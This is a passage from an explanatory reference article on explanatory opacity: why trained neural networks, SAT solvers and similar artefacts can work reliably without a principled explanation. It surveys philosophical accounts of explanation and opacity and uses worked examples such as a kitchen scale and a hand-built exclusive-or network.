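# Explanatory opacity in learned systems: when an artefact works reliably and no one can explain why

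## Explaining how an artefact works

Explanatory opacity is the lack of a principled explanation for an artefact that does its job reliably. The artefact often works very well, but nobody can derive its success from general principles or predict how it would behave if conditions changed. The leading current example is the trained neural network, a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units. A training procedure run on data, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern what the program does.

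Learned systems are an odd case because their makers can inspect everything. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since a researcher can record every weight (the adjustable numbers in a network), every intermediate value and every step of training. They also concede that no unified framework explains why or how networks do as well as they do, and that engineers found their training methods largely by trial and error. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, observe that even designers with full access to the process may not understand how a network learns. Whether someone can see every part of a thing and still lack an explanation of it depends on what counts as an explanation, which is easier to work out with a simpler machine.

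### Three questions about a kitchen scale

A cook tips 500 grams of flour into the pan of a mechanical kitchen scale, and the needle on the dial moves to 500. One way to explain that reading is to describe the events that produced it. The flour pushes the pan down, which stretches a spring. A toothed rod moves with the pan and turns a small gear, which turns the needle.

Why this arrangement of parts can weigh things is a separate question, since many devices with a pan, a rod and a needle could not. The scale works because its spring stretches in proportion to the load. Equal additions of flour therefore move the needle by equal amounts, so the maker can print an evenly spaced dial.

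The scale goes on working in actual kitchens partly because of conditions outside its casing. Cooks weigh light loads such as flour, kitchens do not get hot enough to soften steel, and gravity is only about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator. Someone could know the inside of the scale perfectly and still wrongly expect it to work everywhere. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same 500 grams of flour would move the needle only to about 83.

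Treating these questions as one does little harm for a kitchen scale, because one short account more or less answers them all, but answering one of them for a trained network does not settle the others.

### What makes an explanation principled

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is, but each of the main accounts picks out something real about a weighing scale. On one account, explaining the scale means describing its mechanism, which consists of its parts, what they do, and how their arrangement produces its behaviour. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Someone who knows only that a load goes in and a reading comes out cannot explain the scale in this sense. Similarly, a randomised trial can establish that a drug brings recovery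 without revealing how the drug acts, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*.

The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose model dominated the mid-twentieth century, held that an explanation is a valid argument from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the argument needs. For the scale, that law is Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is the stretch, k the stiffness of the spring and F the force with which it pulls back. At rest, that pull balances the weight of the load, so a mass m stretches the spring by mg/k, where g is the strength of gravity. With a stiffness of 490 newtons per metre, half a kilogram of flour stretches the spring by one centimetre and a kilogram by two. Given the law and these values, the reading is to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*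 recounts that Hempel contrasted this kind of explanation with "a mere sequential narrative", in which one thing happens and then another.

Deriving a fact from a law is not enough to explain it, though. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a cook can deduce the weight of the flour from the needle on the scale, but the reading does not explain the weight. A derivation can also rely on an irrelevant premise. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

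James Woodward's account, which is based on interventions, deals with both problems. He holds that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The spring's stiffness belongs in the explanation because a spring twice as stiff would move the needle half as far. The casing's colour does not, because painting it red would have no effect on the needle. Moving the needle by hand would not change the flour's weight, so the needle's position cannot explain the weight.

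A principled explanation combines the last two accounts. It derives the behaviour from general principles and also covers what would happen if conditions changed. A list of the steps in weighing 500 grams of flour explains only that weighing, but the derivation from Hooke's law covers every load up to the spring's limit and also applies to scales that nobody has built yet.

An explanation needs general principles as well as answers to what-if questions, because the answers alone may not show which details matter. Critics of Woodward, among them Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, have argued that the what-if test on its own always favours the most detailed description available. An atom-by-atom simulation of the scale would answer far more what-if questions than Hooke's law does, but only one run at a time and without showing which atoms mattered. Carl Craver holds that more relevant detail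 generally improves an explanation, while Michael Strevens would remove whatever makes no difference to the outcome. Both need a way to tell which details are relevant, and a complete inventory, which we already have for neural networks, does not supply one.

An artefact is reliable if it succeeds at a stated rate over a stated range of conditions. For example, a scale might read within five grams in 99 weighings out of 100, for loads up to two kilograms at room temperature. The rate means very little without the range. The scale's spring follows Hooke's law only up to a certain stretch, beyond which it deforms or breaks. A manufacturer could measure the success rate by testing the scale, without knowing how springs behave, but the result would apply only to the kinds of weighings tested. Someone who understands the spring can also predict roughly where the range ends.

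### How engineers build and train a neural network

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line (Jurafsky and Martin, *Neural Networks*, 2024). A common choice is max(z, 0), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers arrange units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

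The architecture specifies the number of units and layers, the connections between units, and the fixed function each unit applies. Within this architecture, the weights and biases determine which function from inputs to outputs the network computes, and training searches for settings that give a good one.

For the search, engineers need examples, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names. They also need a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, such as the average squared error. Training usually starts from random weights. In a method called gradient descent, a computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect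 to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times.

Finally, the engineers test the network on examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they usually put it to use; otherwise they change the architecture or training settings and try again. The test score estimates reliability in the sense above, as a success rate under conditions like those the test examples came from.

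This procedure never requires anyone to explain anything. The examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the layers between it and the input should do, which is why engineers call those layers hidden.

### A network small enough to explain

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, give a network that a reader can check by hand. It has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". The formula for the network is

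y = w·max(Wx + b, 0) + c

where x is the pair of inputs, W is a two-by-two table of weights with every entry equal to 1, b = (0, −1) holds the biases of the two hidden units, w = (1, −2) holds the weights from the hidden units to the output, and c = 0. That makes nine numbers in all. There are only four possible inputs.

| Inputs x | Wx | Wx + b | Hidden units, max(Wx + b, 0) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
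| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The table proves that the network is right for every input, but it only replays the computation. The explanation is that one hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, the other is positive only when both are on, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first, so a count of two cancels to zero.

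A reader can use that sentence to predict things that are not in the table, such as how altered versions of the network would behave, without running them. If the −2 is changed to −1, only half of the count of two cancels, so the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on. If it is changed to 0, the network counts the inputs that are on. If a third input is wired in the same way, the network no longer detects "exactly one", because three inputs on give 3 − 2·2 = −1.

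The sentence also helps explain why this arrangement works and a simpler one would not. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute this function. Turning on the second input has to raise the output when the first input is off and lower it when the first is on, and one fixed weight on the second input cannot do both. A plain weighted sum with no hidden layer would minimise squared error by outputting 0.5 for everything. The hidden layer gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of values, after which a weighted sum is enough.

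If we multiply both weights into the second hidden unit and its bias by ten, and divide its outgoing weight by ten, four of the nine numbers change but the output stays the same for every possible input. The output depends on a relation among these numbers rather than on their individual values, and a printout of the weights does not mark that relation.

The network keeps working in use because the four inputs are the only ones possible. Goodfellow and colleagues set aside the question of new data for this example, which is reasonable because there can be none.

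### When there is no such sentence

Goodfellow and colleagues chose this network's weights themselves instead of training it, then showed that the weights work. They note that a real network might have billions of weights, too many to choose this way, and that even on this small task gradient descent would usually not find "clean, easily understood, integer-valued solutions". A trained version would more likely have decimal weights, and someone would have to find the counting and cancelling in them.

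A person could work out how a network with nine numbers works in an afternoon. Just reading a billion weights, at one per second without sleeping, would take about 32 years. The number of cases to consider is probably a bigger problem than the reading time. In the small network, either both hidden units are at zero, only the first is positive, or both are positive, and within each of these patterns the network reduces to a simple sum. A single layer of a thousand such units allows as many as 2^1,000 patterns, which is too many for anyone to go through one by one.

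For any one input, a computer can print every product and sum that led to the network's output. This record is a complete account of how the network produced that result, but nobody could use it. Engineers lack a short statement of which sums matter and why. Without one, they cannot explain why these weights work when others would not, or predict the effect of changing a weight without making the change and running the network again. Their main reason to expect the network to keep working is its test score, which is weak evidence about inputs unlike those in the test.

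Researchers have found explanations of this kind for parts of some networks of realistic size, so size alone does not rule them out. Simon and colleagues expect a general theory to emerge, and they describe the obstacle as complexity and "not *opacity*", because every quantity can be measured. This uses "opaque" narrowly, to mean hidden. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements. If the relevant elements of a network include relations among its weights that nobody has yet identified, the network can be opaque in Humphreys's sense even though every number in it can be inspected.

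## Epistemic opacity and its rival definitions

Most philosophers who write about opacity in computing start from a definition by Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. The paper replied to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that computer simulations raise few new philosophical problems, if any. Humphreys thought they raised several, one of which was that a simulation performs so many calculations between its starting assumptions and its result that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

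He called a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements, and essentially epistemically opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes knowing all of them impossible. In symbols, if E is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is the set of elements that agent X knows at time t, the process is opaque to X at t whenever E contains an element that is not in K(X, t).

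Not knowing one relevant element is therefore enough to make a process opaque. Humphreys says in a footnote that readers can construct their own definitions of partial and full opacity, but his basic definition doesn't allow for degrees. A process can be essentially opaque even if each of its elements can be known individually. For example, a researcher can look up any one weight in a network of a billion weights and still be unable to know them all.

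### The process, the agent and the time

The definition applies to processes, so anyone who uses it has to say which process they mean. A neural network involves at least two processes, the training that set its weights and the calculation it performs on each new input. A person might follow one but not the other.

Opacity is also relative to an agent. The nine-number network that computes "exclusive or" is opaque to someone who can only switch its inputs on and off and read the output, but clear to someone who has worked through its weights. A bank's lending software may be opaque to a loan applicant even though the bank's engineers know how it reached its decision. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this shallow opacity, because the institution running the system could find out the reasons. It calls opacity standard when the experts do not know the reasons either, and deep when they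 could not possibly find out.

People often call a system opaque without saying to whom. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) suggests reading such claims as "opaque to a human being, or to a scientist of average ability". The choice of agent can matter a good deal, since Humphreys wanted to allow for computers that judge some scientific questions better than people do.

Because the definition makes opacity relative to a time, a process can stop being opaque. Humphreys considers equations that scientists can solve only by long computation. If mathematicians discovered functions that solved them directly, he says, the opacity would disappear, even though the equations would be the same.

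The definition of essential opacity refers to the agent's nature but not to a time. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) takes the impossibility of knowing such a system to be practical rather than logical, because it depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better research tools could make some essentially opaque systems knowable, so the notion is weaker than the word "essential" suggests.

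### Which elements are relevant

The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Humphreys says only that an element's relevance depends on the kind of process. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step to be convinced of the theorem, and another finds it too trivial to mention. He also cites scientific instruments, where philosophers have long disagreed about whether users must know what happens inside an instrument before they can trust its display.

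Beisbart objects that this leaves two things unclear. One is what it takes to know an element. Knowing it could mean knowing that a computation took place, what it was for, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether its answer was correct.

The other is how finely to divide the process. Someone could describe a climate simulation as a single computation that solves some equations, as a series of computations that each give the state of the climate at one moment, or as an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Large elements are clearly relevant, but there are few enough of them that a scientist can know their results, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are small, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant, so the simulation may still not be opaque.

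The same problem arises with a trained network. "The network turned this photograph into the word *cat*" describes one large element, which anyone watching the screen knows. The network may perform billions of multiplications to produce that answer, but most of them probably make no difference to it individually. If the network is opaque in an interesting way, the relevant elements must be between these two scales, perhaps in groups of weights that work together, and the definition does not help find them.

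### Reasons for not knowing

Humphreys defines opacity by an agent's lack of knowledge, whatever the cause. Jenna Burrell sorted the causes in a 2016 paper on machine learning. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* lists her three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from how algorithms work at the scale at which people apply them. She traced the third to a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and human-scale reasoning. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes this passage.

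The mismatch arises because gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce error, whether or not a person could name the resulting combinations. A loan officer might reason from an applicant's income and past debts, while a network might use thousands of small interactions among those figures and others, none of which matches a reason the officer would recognise.

Burrell's division is useful mainly because the causes need different remedies. A court order could help a rejected applicant who faces a secret system. If the bank then publishes the program and the applicant cannot read it, a programming course or a hired expert would help. Neither would remove the mismatch, because an expert who has every weight and knows exactly how networks operate may still be unable to say why this one rejected the applicant. Only this last form of opacity helps explain why a learned system can puzzle its own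 makers.

### Levels of a program

Creel asks what skilled people with full access to a system might still not know about it. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn the system's inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

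A program that sorts names alphabetically shows the difference. Its algorithm might be to go through the list repeatedly, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, until the whole list is in order. Programmers could write this in many languages and in many ways, so someone could know the algorithm without knowing how a given piece of code is structured. Someone who knew both might still not know why a particular run failed, if the cause was a faulty memory chip or a damaged file.

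Conversely, a program's code can be readable when its overall algorithm is unclear. Climate modellers join separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and often get them to work together by adding patches, or "kludges", that have no basis in theory. A programmer may be able to read each patch, but the patches can change what the whole program does, so the algorithm the modellers started with may no longer describe it.

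Creel's distinction helps narrow down which kinds of transparency a neural network lacks. Run transparency is fairly easy to get, at least as a record, because a computer can log every value. Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Engineers know the first because they chose it, but they usually know the second only as a full list of weights, which is unhelpful. It is harder to say whether a network has structural transparency. The code that multiplies and adds may be short and easy to read, but it is the same whether the network recognises cats or assesses loans, so understanding the code does little to explain the result.

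Creel hopes that separating the levels will let scientists seek the kind of transparency a task needs, even when they cannot achieve full transparency. She also corrects one detail in Humphreys's description of simulations as "so fast and so complex" that people cannot understand them. She argues that speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, yet anyone can examine it afterwards.

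### Who is asking, and why

Zednik addresses relevance more directly, proposing that an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. He also requires that the agent already know the element. Taken literally, this would make opacity impossible, so he presumably means elements that the agent could cite once they knew them. Different elements are relevant to different people because they want different things explained.

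Zednik's example is software that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant from details such as income, age and home address. A bank teller who uses it needs to know what information to enter and which output to pass on. An engineer who has to improve it needs to know about the internal variables that connect the inputs to the output. Zednik points out that many deep networks learn to represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not map neatly onto single weights, and that knowing these representations is arguably more useful to the engineer than knowing the weights.

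Facchini and Termine criticise Burrell and Creel for looking only at a system's inner structure and functioning, as a computer scientist would. They report that neuroscientists who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than systems of explicit rules, because a network can show how a slightly brain-like system might perform a visual task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, because neither reveals the biological mechanism. Facchini and Termine call the biologist's problem link opacity, and distinguish it from access opacity, which concerns how the system itself works.

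The biologist's complaint is about the disease. Every branch of the decision tree could be printed clearly on one page, and the biologist could still learn nothing from it about mutations. This isn't evidence that nobody understands the tree. But the two problems overlap when someone asks why a predictor succeeds, because part of the answer may lie in the world it makes predictions about, just as a kitchen scale works partly because of gravity.

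Beisbart objects that if relevance depends on interests, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked, which seems wrong. Specifying the question about the process before asking whether the process is opaque avoids this problem.

 Once someone has asked why a network recognises cats, which elements bear on the answer no longer depends on how much anyone cares.

### Whether everything is opaque

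Nobody knows every element of anything, so the definition may be too easy to satisfy. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) argued that neither users nor engineers can follow in real time the steps leading to the output of a large language model (a neural network trained on text to produce text), and that it is not obvious they could do so afterwards. In June 2026 a commenter raised the objection by asking whether the notion also applied to cars, phones, refrigerators and the pasteurisation of milk, which the commenter did not understand either. Müller similarly remarks that people hardly ever know all the relevant facts.

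Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so the answer depends on the circumstances. Another commenter offered a more useful test, based on whether the relevant experts, rather than the owner, can work out why the thing failed. Experts can usually trace a broken mountain bike part to a manufacturing defect, and dairy experts can find out why a batch of milk spoiled. Schliesser thinks, however, that investigators might establish that a language model's output contributed to a disaster without being confident about which instructions or internal states produced that output.

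A defender of the definition can also point to the word "relevant". A refrigerator engineer does not know the position of every coolant molecule but does not need to, because pressure and temperature are enough to explain the cooling. This is a good reply for refrigerators, because engineers can use thermodynamics to work out which details to ignore. It is less help with a trained network, for which they have no comparable theory.

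Beisbart proposes replacing the all-or-nothing definition with a graded one, in which a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A refrigerator would then be slightly opaque and a climate simulation much more so, and a single unknown element would add little to a method's opacity.

These replies answer most of the objection, but it remains a fair complaint about how people use the word "opaque". Someone who says "neural networks are opaque" conveys very little without also saying to whom they are opaque and what that person is trying to explain.

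### Whether reliability is enough

It is often reasonable to rely on doctors and accountants whose reasoning we cannot follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued similarly in 2018 that opaque computer simulations can produce knowledge, and that their reliability can justify trusting them even when many of their elements are unknown. If so, a definition of opacity that focuses on unknown elements may miss what matters.

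Durán and Formanek also revised the definition, calling a process opaque to an agent who lacks access to the steps of a justification and cannot survey them all. Beisbart explains that they treat a simulation as a long argument, with the model's equations and starting conditions as premises and the outcome as the conclusion. The simulation is opaque if nobody can check the argument by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps so that neighbouring regions differ, is a well-known case from mathematics. It relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a person to check in a reasonable time.

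This version avoids the problem of how finely to divide a computation, because the whole is too long to check however one divides it. But Beisbart points out that modellers already knew about the difficulty of checking and have ways of dealing with it, which they call verification. They usually test a program on problems whose solutions they know.

The revised definition also fits simulations better than it fits trained networks. A modeller starts with equations, so it makes sense to ask whether the program solved them correctly. A network's engineers start with examples and have no equations for recognising a cat. Nobody doubts the computer's arithmetic, and checking all of it by hand would not show whether the animal in the photograph was a cat.

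Durán and Formanek seem to be largely right about trust. A cook with a well-tested kitchen scale can know that the flour weighs 500 grams without having heard of Hooke's law. Humphreys would probably not object, since in a 2004 book, which Creel quotes, he recommended that scientists stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be eliminated and improve their models by trial and error. The argument has more force against people who infer that a system is untrustworthy simply because it is opaque.

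Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters, but gives two reasons to want transparency as well. On several leading accounts of explanation, a scientist who can see only inputs and outputs cannot explain anything. Transparency also helps people find faults, particularly when they have no independent way to check a result. In one of her examples, from the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected every second. A proposal to have deep-learning algorithms do the sorting alarmed some physicists there. If the software discarded an important kind of collision that nobody had thought to test for, the loss might never show up in its success rate.

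Müller adds a reason that applies to decisions about people. When a computer rejects someone's credit application, that person wants a justification, and learning that the system is right 95 per cent of the time does not tell them what was wrong with their application.

So reliability can settle whether to believe an output, within the range of conditions tested. It does not explain why the system is reliable, and a person could accept everything Durán and Formanek say about trust and still want to know why.

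### An umbrella word or a narrower one

Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, starts by collecting what working scientists and commentators say when they call machine learning opaque. They describe particular things that are hard to do, such as accurately predicting what a model will do. He treats these difficulties as symptoms and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis.

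He answers that this opacity is one of several causes of the difficulties. Some forms of machine learning are opaque in that sense, but another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

Humphreys quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that illustrates what such a description adds. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, the scientist would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Physicists already have the concept of temperature, so they would at least know what to look for. Researchers who study a trained network have the equivalent of the tape, but often do not know which concepts they need.

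Beisbart sees two ways to tidy up the vocabulary. "Opacity" could be an umbrella word for all the difficulties people have with machine learning, or it could name one specific problem that does much to explain the rest. The umbrella use is closer to how people talk, but it allows two researchers to agree that a network is opaque when one means that the company will not release the weights and the other means that nobody can interpret them. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that the AI literature has no agreed definition of epistemic opacity, although writers cite Humphreys's most often. Philosophers have not settled the meaning of "explanatory opacity" either, so it is best taken as a working label for one narrower problem, the lack of a principled explanation.

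### Knowing every element without an explanation

The narrower problem can remain even when someone knows all the elements. Beisbart (2021) imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked each one. She knows that a certain variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not grasp that the second fact holds because of the first, together with the values of two other variables. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

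Beisbart also gives a real example, the climate model HadCM3, which predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In one sense it is easy to know why the simulation gave that figure. The modellers set certain starting conditions and equations, the program solved the equations accurately enough, and 0.44 metres is the result. Understanding why is much harder. Drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, Beisbart holds that it requires being able to work out how the result would differ if, for example, the modellers had represented clouds differently. People generally cannot do this without running the simulation again.

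A trained network's output can be explained in the same trivial way. The network labelled the photograph "cat" because these weights, applied to these pixels, produce that label. This explanation is true, but it does not help anyone predict how the network would label a photograph of a cat in an unusual pose.

Humphreys could respond that the connections Susan fails to grasp are relevant elements, in which case his definition would correctly classify the simulation as opaque to her. But he would still have to specify which of the many relations among the computations are relevant, and the natural answer is "the ones that explain the outcome". The definition would then depend on a prior account of explanation, which it was not meant to provide.

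People can also explain how a device works without knowing every detail of it. An engineer, for example, can explain a kitchen scale with Hooke's law while knowing almost nothing about the individual atoms in its spring.

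## Ordinary ignorance of a mechanism and explanatory opacity

When people cannot explain why a reliable artefact works, they are usually missing a particular piece of information. A part may be hidden, nobody may have made the right measurement, or scientists may not yet have discovered the law the artefact depends on. This is ordinary ignorance of a mechanism. A trained network seems to be a different case, because its engineers have every parameter and know every rule for combining them, but still cannot explain why it succeeds.

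The following definition is this reference's own. An artefact is explanatorily opaque to a community at a given time if:

1. it works reliably over a known range of conditions;
2. its parts and the rules they follow are open to inspection; and
3. the community's best efforts have not produced a principled explanation of its success.

The broad sense drops the strict sense's requirement that the parts and rules be open to inspection, so it also covers artefacts whose insides nobody can examine. The essay *The Disappointing Power of Statistics* uses the phrase broadly, for any case in which "an artefact functions reliably whilst the mechanism producing that function resists principled account". Its examples include steam engines and aerofoils as well as AI.

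The words "best efforts" exclude artefacts that lack an explanation only because nobody has looked for one. If a farmer makes a gate latch from scrap metal and no engineer examines it, the latch is not opaque in either sense.

### Seven artefacts that someone cannot explain

In the table below, the community is everyone with relevant expertise, so an artefact is not opaque if any expert can explain it.

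| Artefact | What is missing | What would supply it | Opaque to the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sealed watch | A view of the gears | Access: open the case | In neither sense |
| A sauce with a secret recipe | The ingredients and steps | Access: the maker reveals them | In neither sense |
| A car, for a driver who knows no mechanics | Knowledge that mechanics already have | Training | In neither sense |
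| A drug with an unknown target | A fact about the body | A measurement, and perhaps a new law of biology | In the broad sense only |
| A giant lookup table of correct answers | Sometimes nothing, sometimes the rule behind the answers | The table's history, or a shorter description | Only if nobody can say why the answers are right |
| A decision tree with a million branches | A summary of what the branches do together | A shorter description | In both senses, if nobody has found a summary |
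| A network with every weight printed out | An account of which relations among the weights matter | A shorter description | In both senses |

The watch, the sauce and the car puzzle only people who lack something that others have. Müller would call the driver's problem shallow, since experts do not share it. But a community of castaways who had never seen clockwork, and could not open the watch, would find it opaque in the broad sense. If they opened it, studied the gears and still could not work out why the watch kept time, it would be opaque to them in the strict sense too.

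Access to the details of how something is made does not always explain why it works. A leaked recipe for mayonnaise would list egg yolk, oil and vinegar and the order in which to mix them, but it would not explain why the oil and vinegar stay together. A food chemist could explain that they do so because molecules in the egg yolk coat the droplets of oil.

The drug example shows that "its parts" has to cover more than the artefact itself. Chemists may know the position of every atom in a pill and still not know which protein in the body it acts on. They can inspect the pill but not the relevant part of the body, or at least nobody has found that part yet. If only the pill's parts counted, every drug with a known formula and an unknown target would be opaque in the strict sense, and the two senses would hardly differ.

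Lookup tables can be correct for different reasons. A telephone directory with a million entries gives the right number for each name because the telephone company assigned the numbers and then printed them. No rule connects the names with the numbers, and nobody needs one to explain why the directory works. A printed table of the products of all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 also has a million entries, but the rule for multiplication can replace the whole table and also gives products beyond it. If someone found a table of correct answers with no record of who made it or how, they would lack the kind of history that explains why the directory works.

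A trained network, like the directory, has been fitted to correct answers, but that does not explain why it works on new cases. A good network can classify photographs taken after its training ended, whereas a directory is useless for a name that is not in it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, notes that many networks have so many adjustable numbers for the size of their training sets that one would expect them to fit the training examples too closely and do badly on new ones. They usually do well, and Räz found several promising proposals for why, but no satisfactory answer.

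A decision tree is a series of questions, each of which leads to another question or to a final answer. A tree for lending might ask whether the applicant earns more than £30,000, and then whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. If every question has two possible answers, a tree with a million end points can reach any one of them in about 20 questions. A rejected applicant could read the whole path to the decision in a minute or two, but nobody could read all million paths and explain why the tree as a whole predicts repayment well.

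*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes John Zerilli's distinction between tractable, intelligible and fathomable models. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible to the extent that people can understand its elements and how they relate, and fathomable to the extent that a person can immediately grasp how it turns inputs into outputs. Duede's example of an intelligible but unfathomable model is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Trained networks are tractable, but Duede thinks they are neither intelligible nor fathomable, even though they are "fully transparent" in a purely mathematical sense.

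Printing the weights would help very little. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that the numbers in a model with 200 billion weights, printed in 14-point type, would fill about 46 square miles, enough to cover San Francisco. But the million-branch tree has a similar problem, even though it is much smaller and anyone can read its parts. So the strict sense does not apply only to neural networks.

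### The argument for a difference in kind

The table suggests that the network's engineers lack something quite unlike what the drug's makers lack. As an argument, this runs:

1. All the facts about the network's parts are available.
2. A principled explanation needs a description that is shorter and more general than those facts.
3. Nobody has such a description.
4. Therefore, what is missing is not a fact about the parts.

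Researchers' description of a trained network is in one sense complete. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights.

If engineers have all the facts about the parts, none of those facts can be what is missing. The claims about description are needed to show that something is missing, because someone who thought a list of weights was already a good explanation would accept that engineers have all the facts and conclude that they have nothing left to explain.

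### How far inspection goes

The claim that all the facts are available is stronger for networks than for almost anything else scientists study. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts networks with the objects of physics. A physicist's equations model a material thing, which may not behave as they predict. A network is software, so mathematics and code specify it completely. Nguyen argues that when researchers fail to predict what a network will do, it is usually because the system is hard to make sense of, not because their mathematics misdescribes it.

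There are two exceptions. First, a company may keep its weights secret, leaving outside researchers ordinarily ignorant, and access would help them. The second is more serious, because part of the reason for a network's success may lie in the world it makes predictions about. If a network identifies cancerous moles from photographs, explaining why the features it uses are associated with cancer might take a clinical study that nobody has done.

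The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls this kind of gap "link uncertainty", which she describes as a "lack of scientific and empirical evidence supporting the link" between a model and the phenomenon it is about (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). She argues that this uncertainty, rather than complexity or opacity as such, limits the understanding scientists can get from a model. She is concerned with understanding things like cancer, but the point also applies to explaining why a network succeeds, since the network would fail if the link did not hold.

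So at least part of what people lack when they cannot explain a network may be ordinary evidence, but that is probably not all they lack. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of deep learning must explain both the structure in data and how networks learn it. They point out that researchers can inspect every training example but have so far found no simple description of the patterns in the data. Here too, at least some of the difficulty remains after people have examined everything available.

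An artefact with no outside world to worry about would be a cleaner test of the argument, and computer science has one.

### A readable program without an explanation

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a set of requirements on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. For example, "a or b", "b or not a", and "not b" cannot all hold, because the third makes b false, and then the first requires a to be true while the second requires it to be false. The obvious method is to try every combination of values, but n variables have 2^n combinations, and for 300 variables that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists widely believe that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the work required for the hardest cases.

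Engineers nevertheless routinely use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, often with formulas containing millions of variables. Most modern solvers work by conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for a variable, derives the consequences, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies a combination of guesses that caused it, adds a requirement that rules out that combination, and backtracks.

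A correctly written solver always gets the right answer given enough time, so what needs explaining is its speed. People designed these programs, and anyone can read them. Each formula contains everything that bears on its answer, so no outside evidence, such as a clinical study, could be missing. Yet Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, write that decades of work have not produced a rigorous account of which practical formulas these solvers can handle quickly, or why.

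Researchers have proposed several explanations. One was that a formula's difficulty depends on the number of requirements per variable, which works well for random formulas but not for industrial ones. Another was that industrial formulas are easy because their variables fall into loosely connected clusters.

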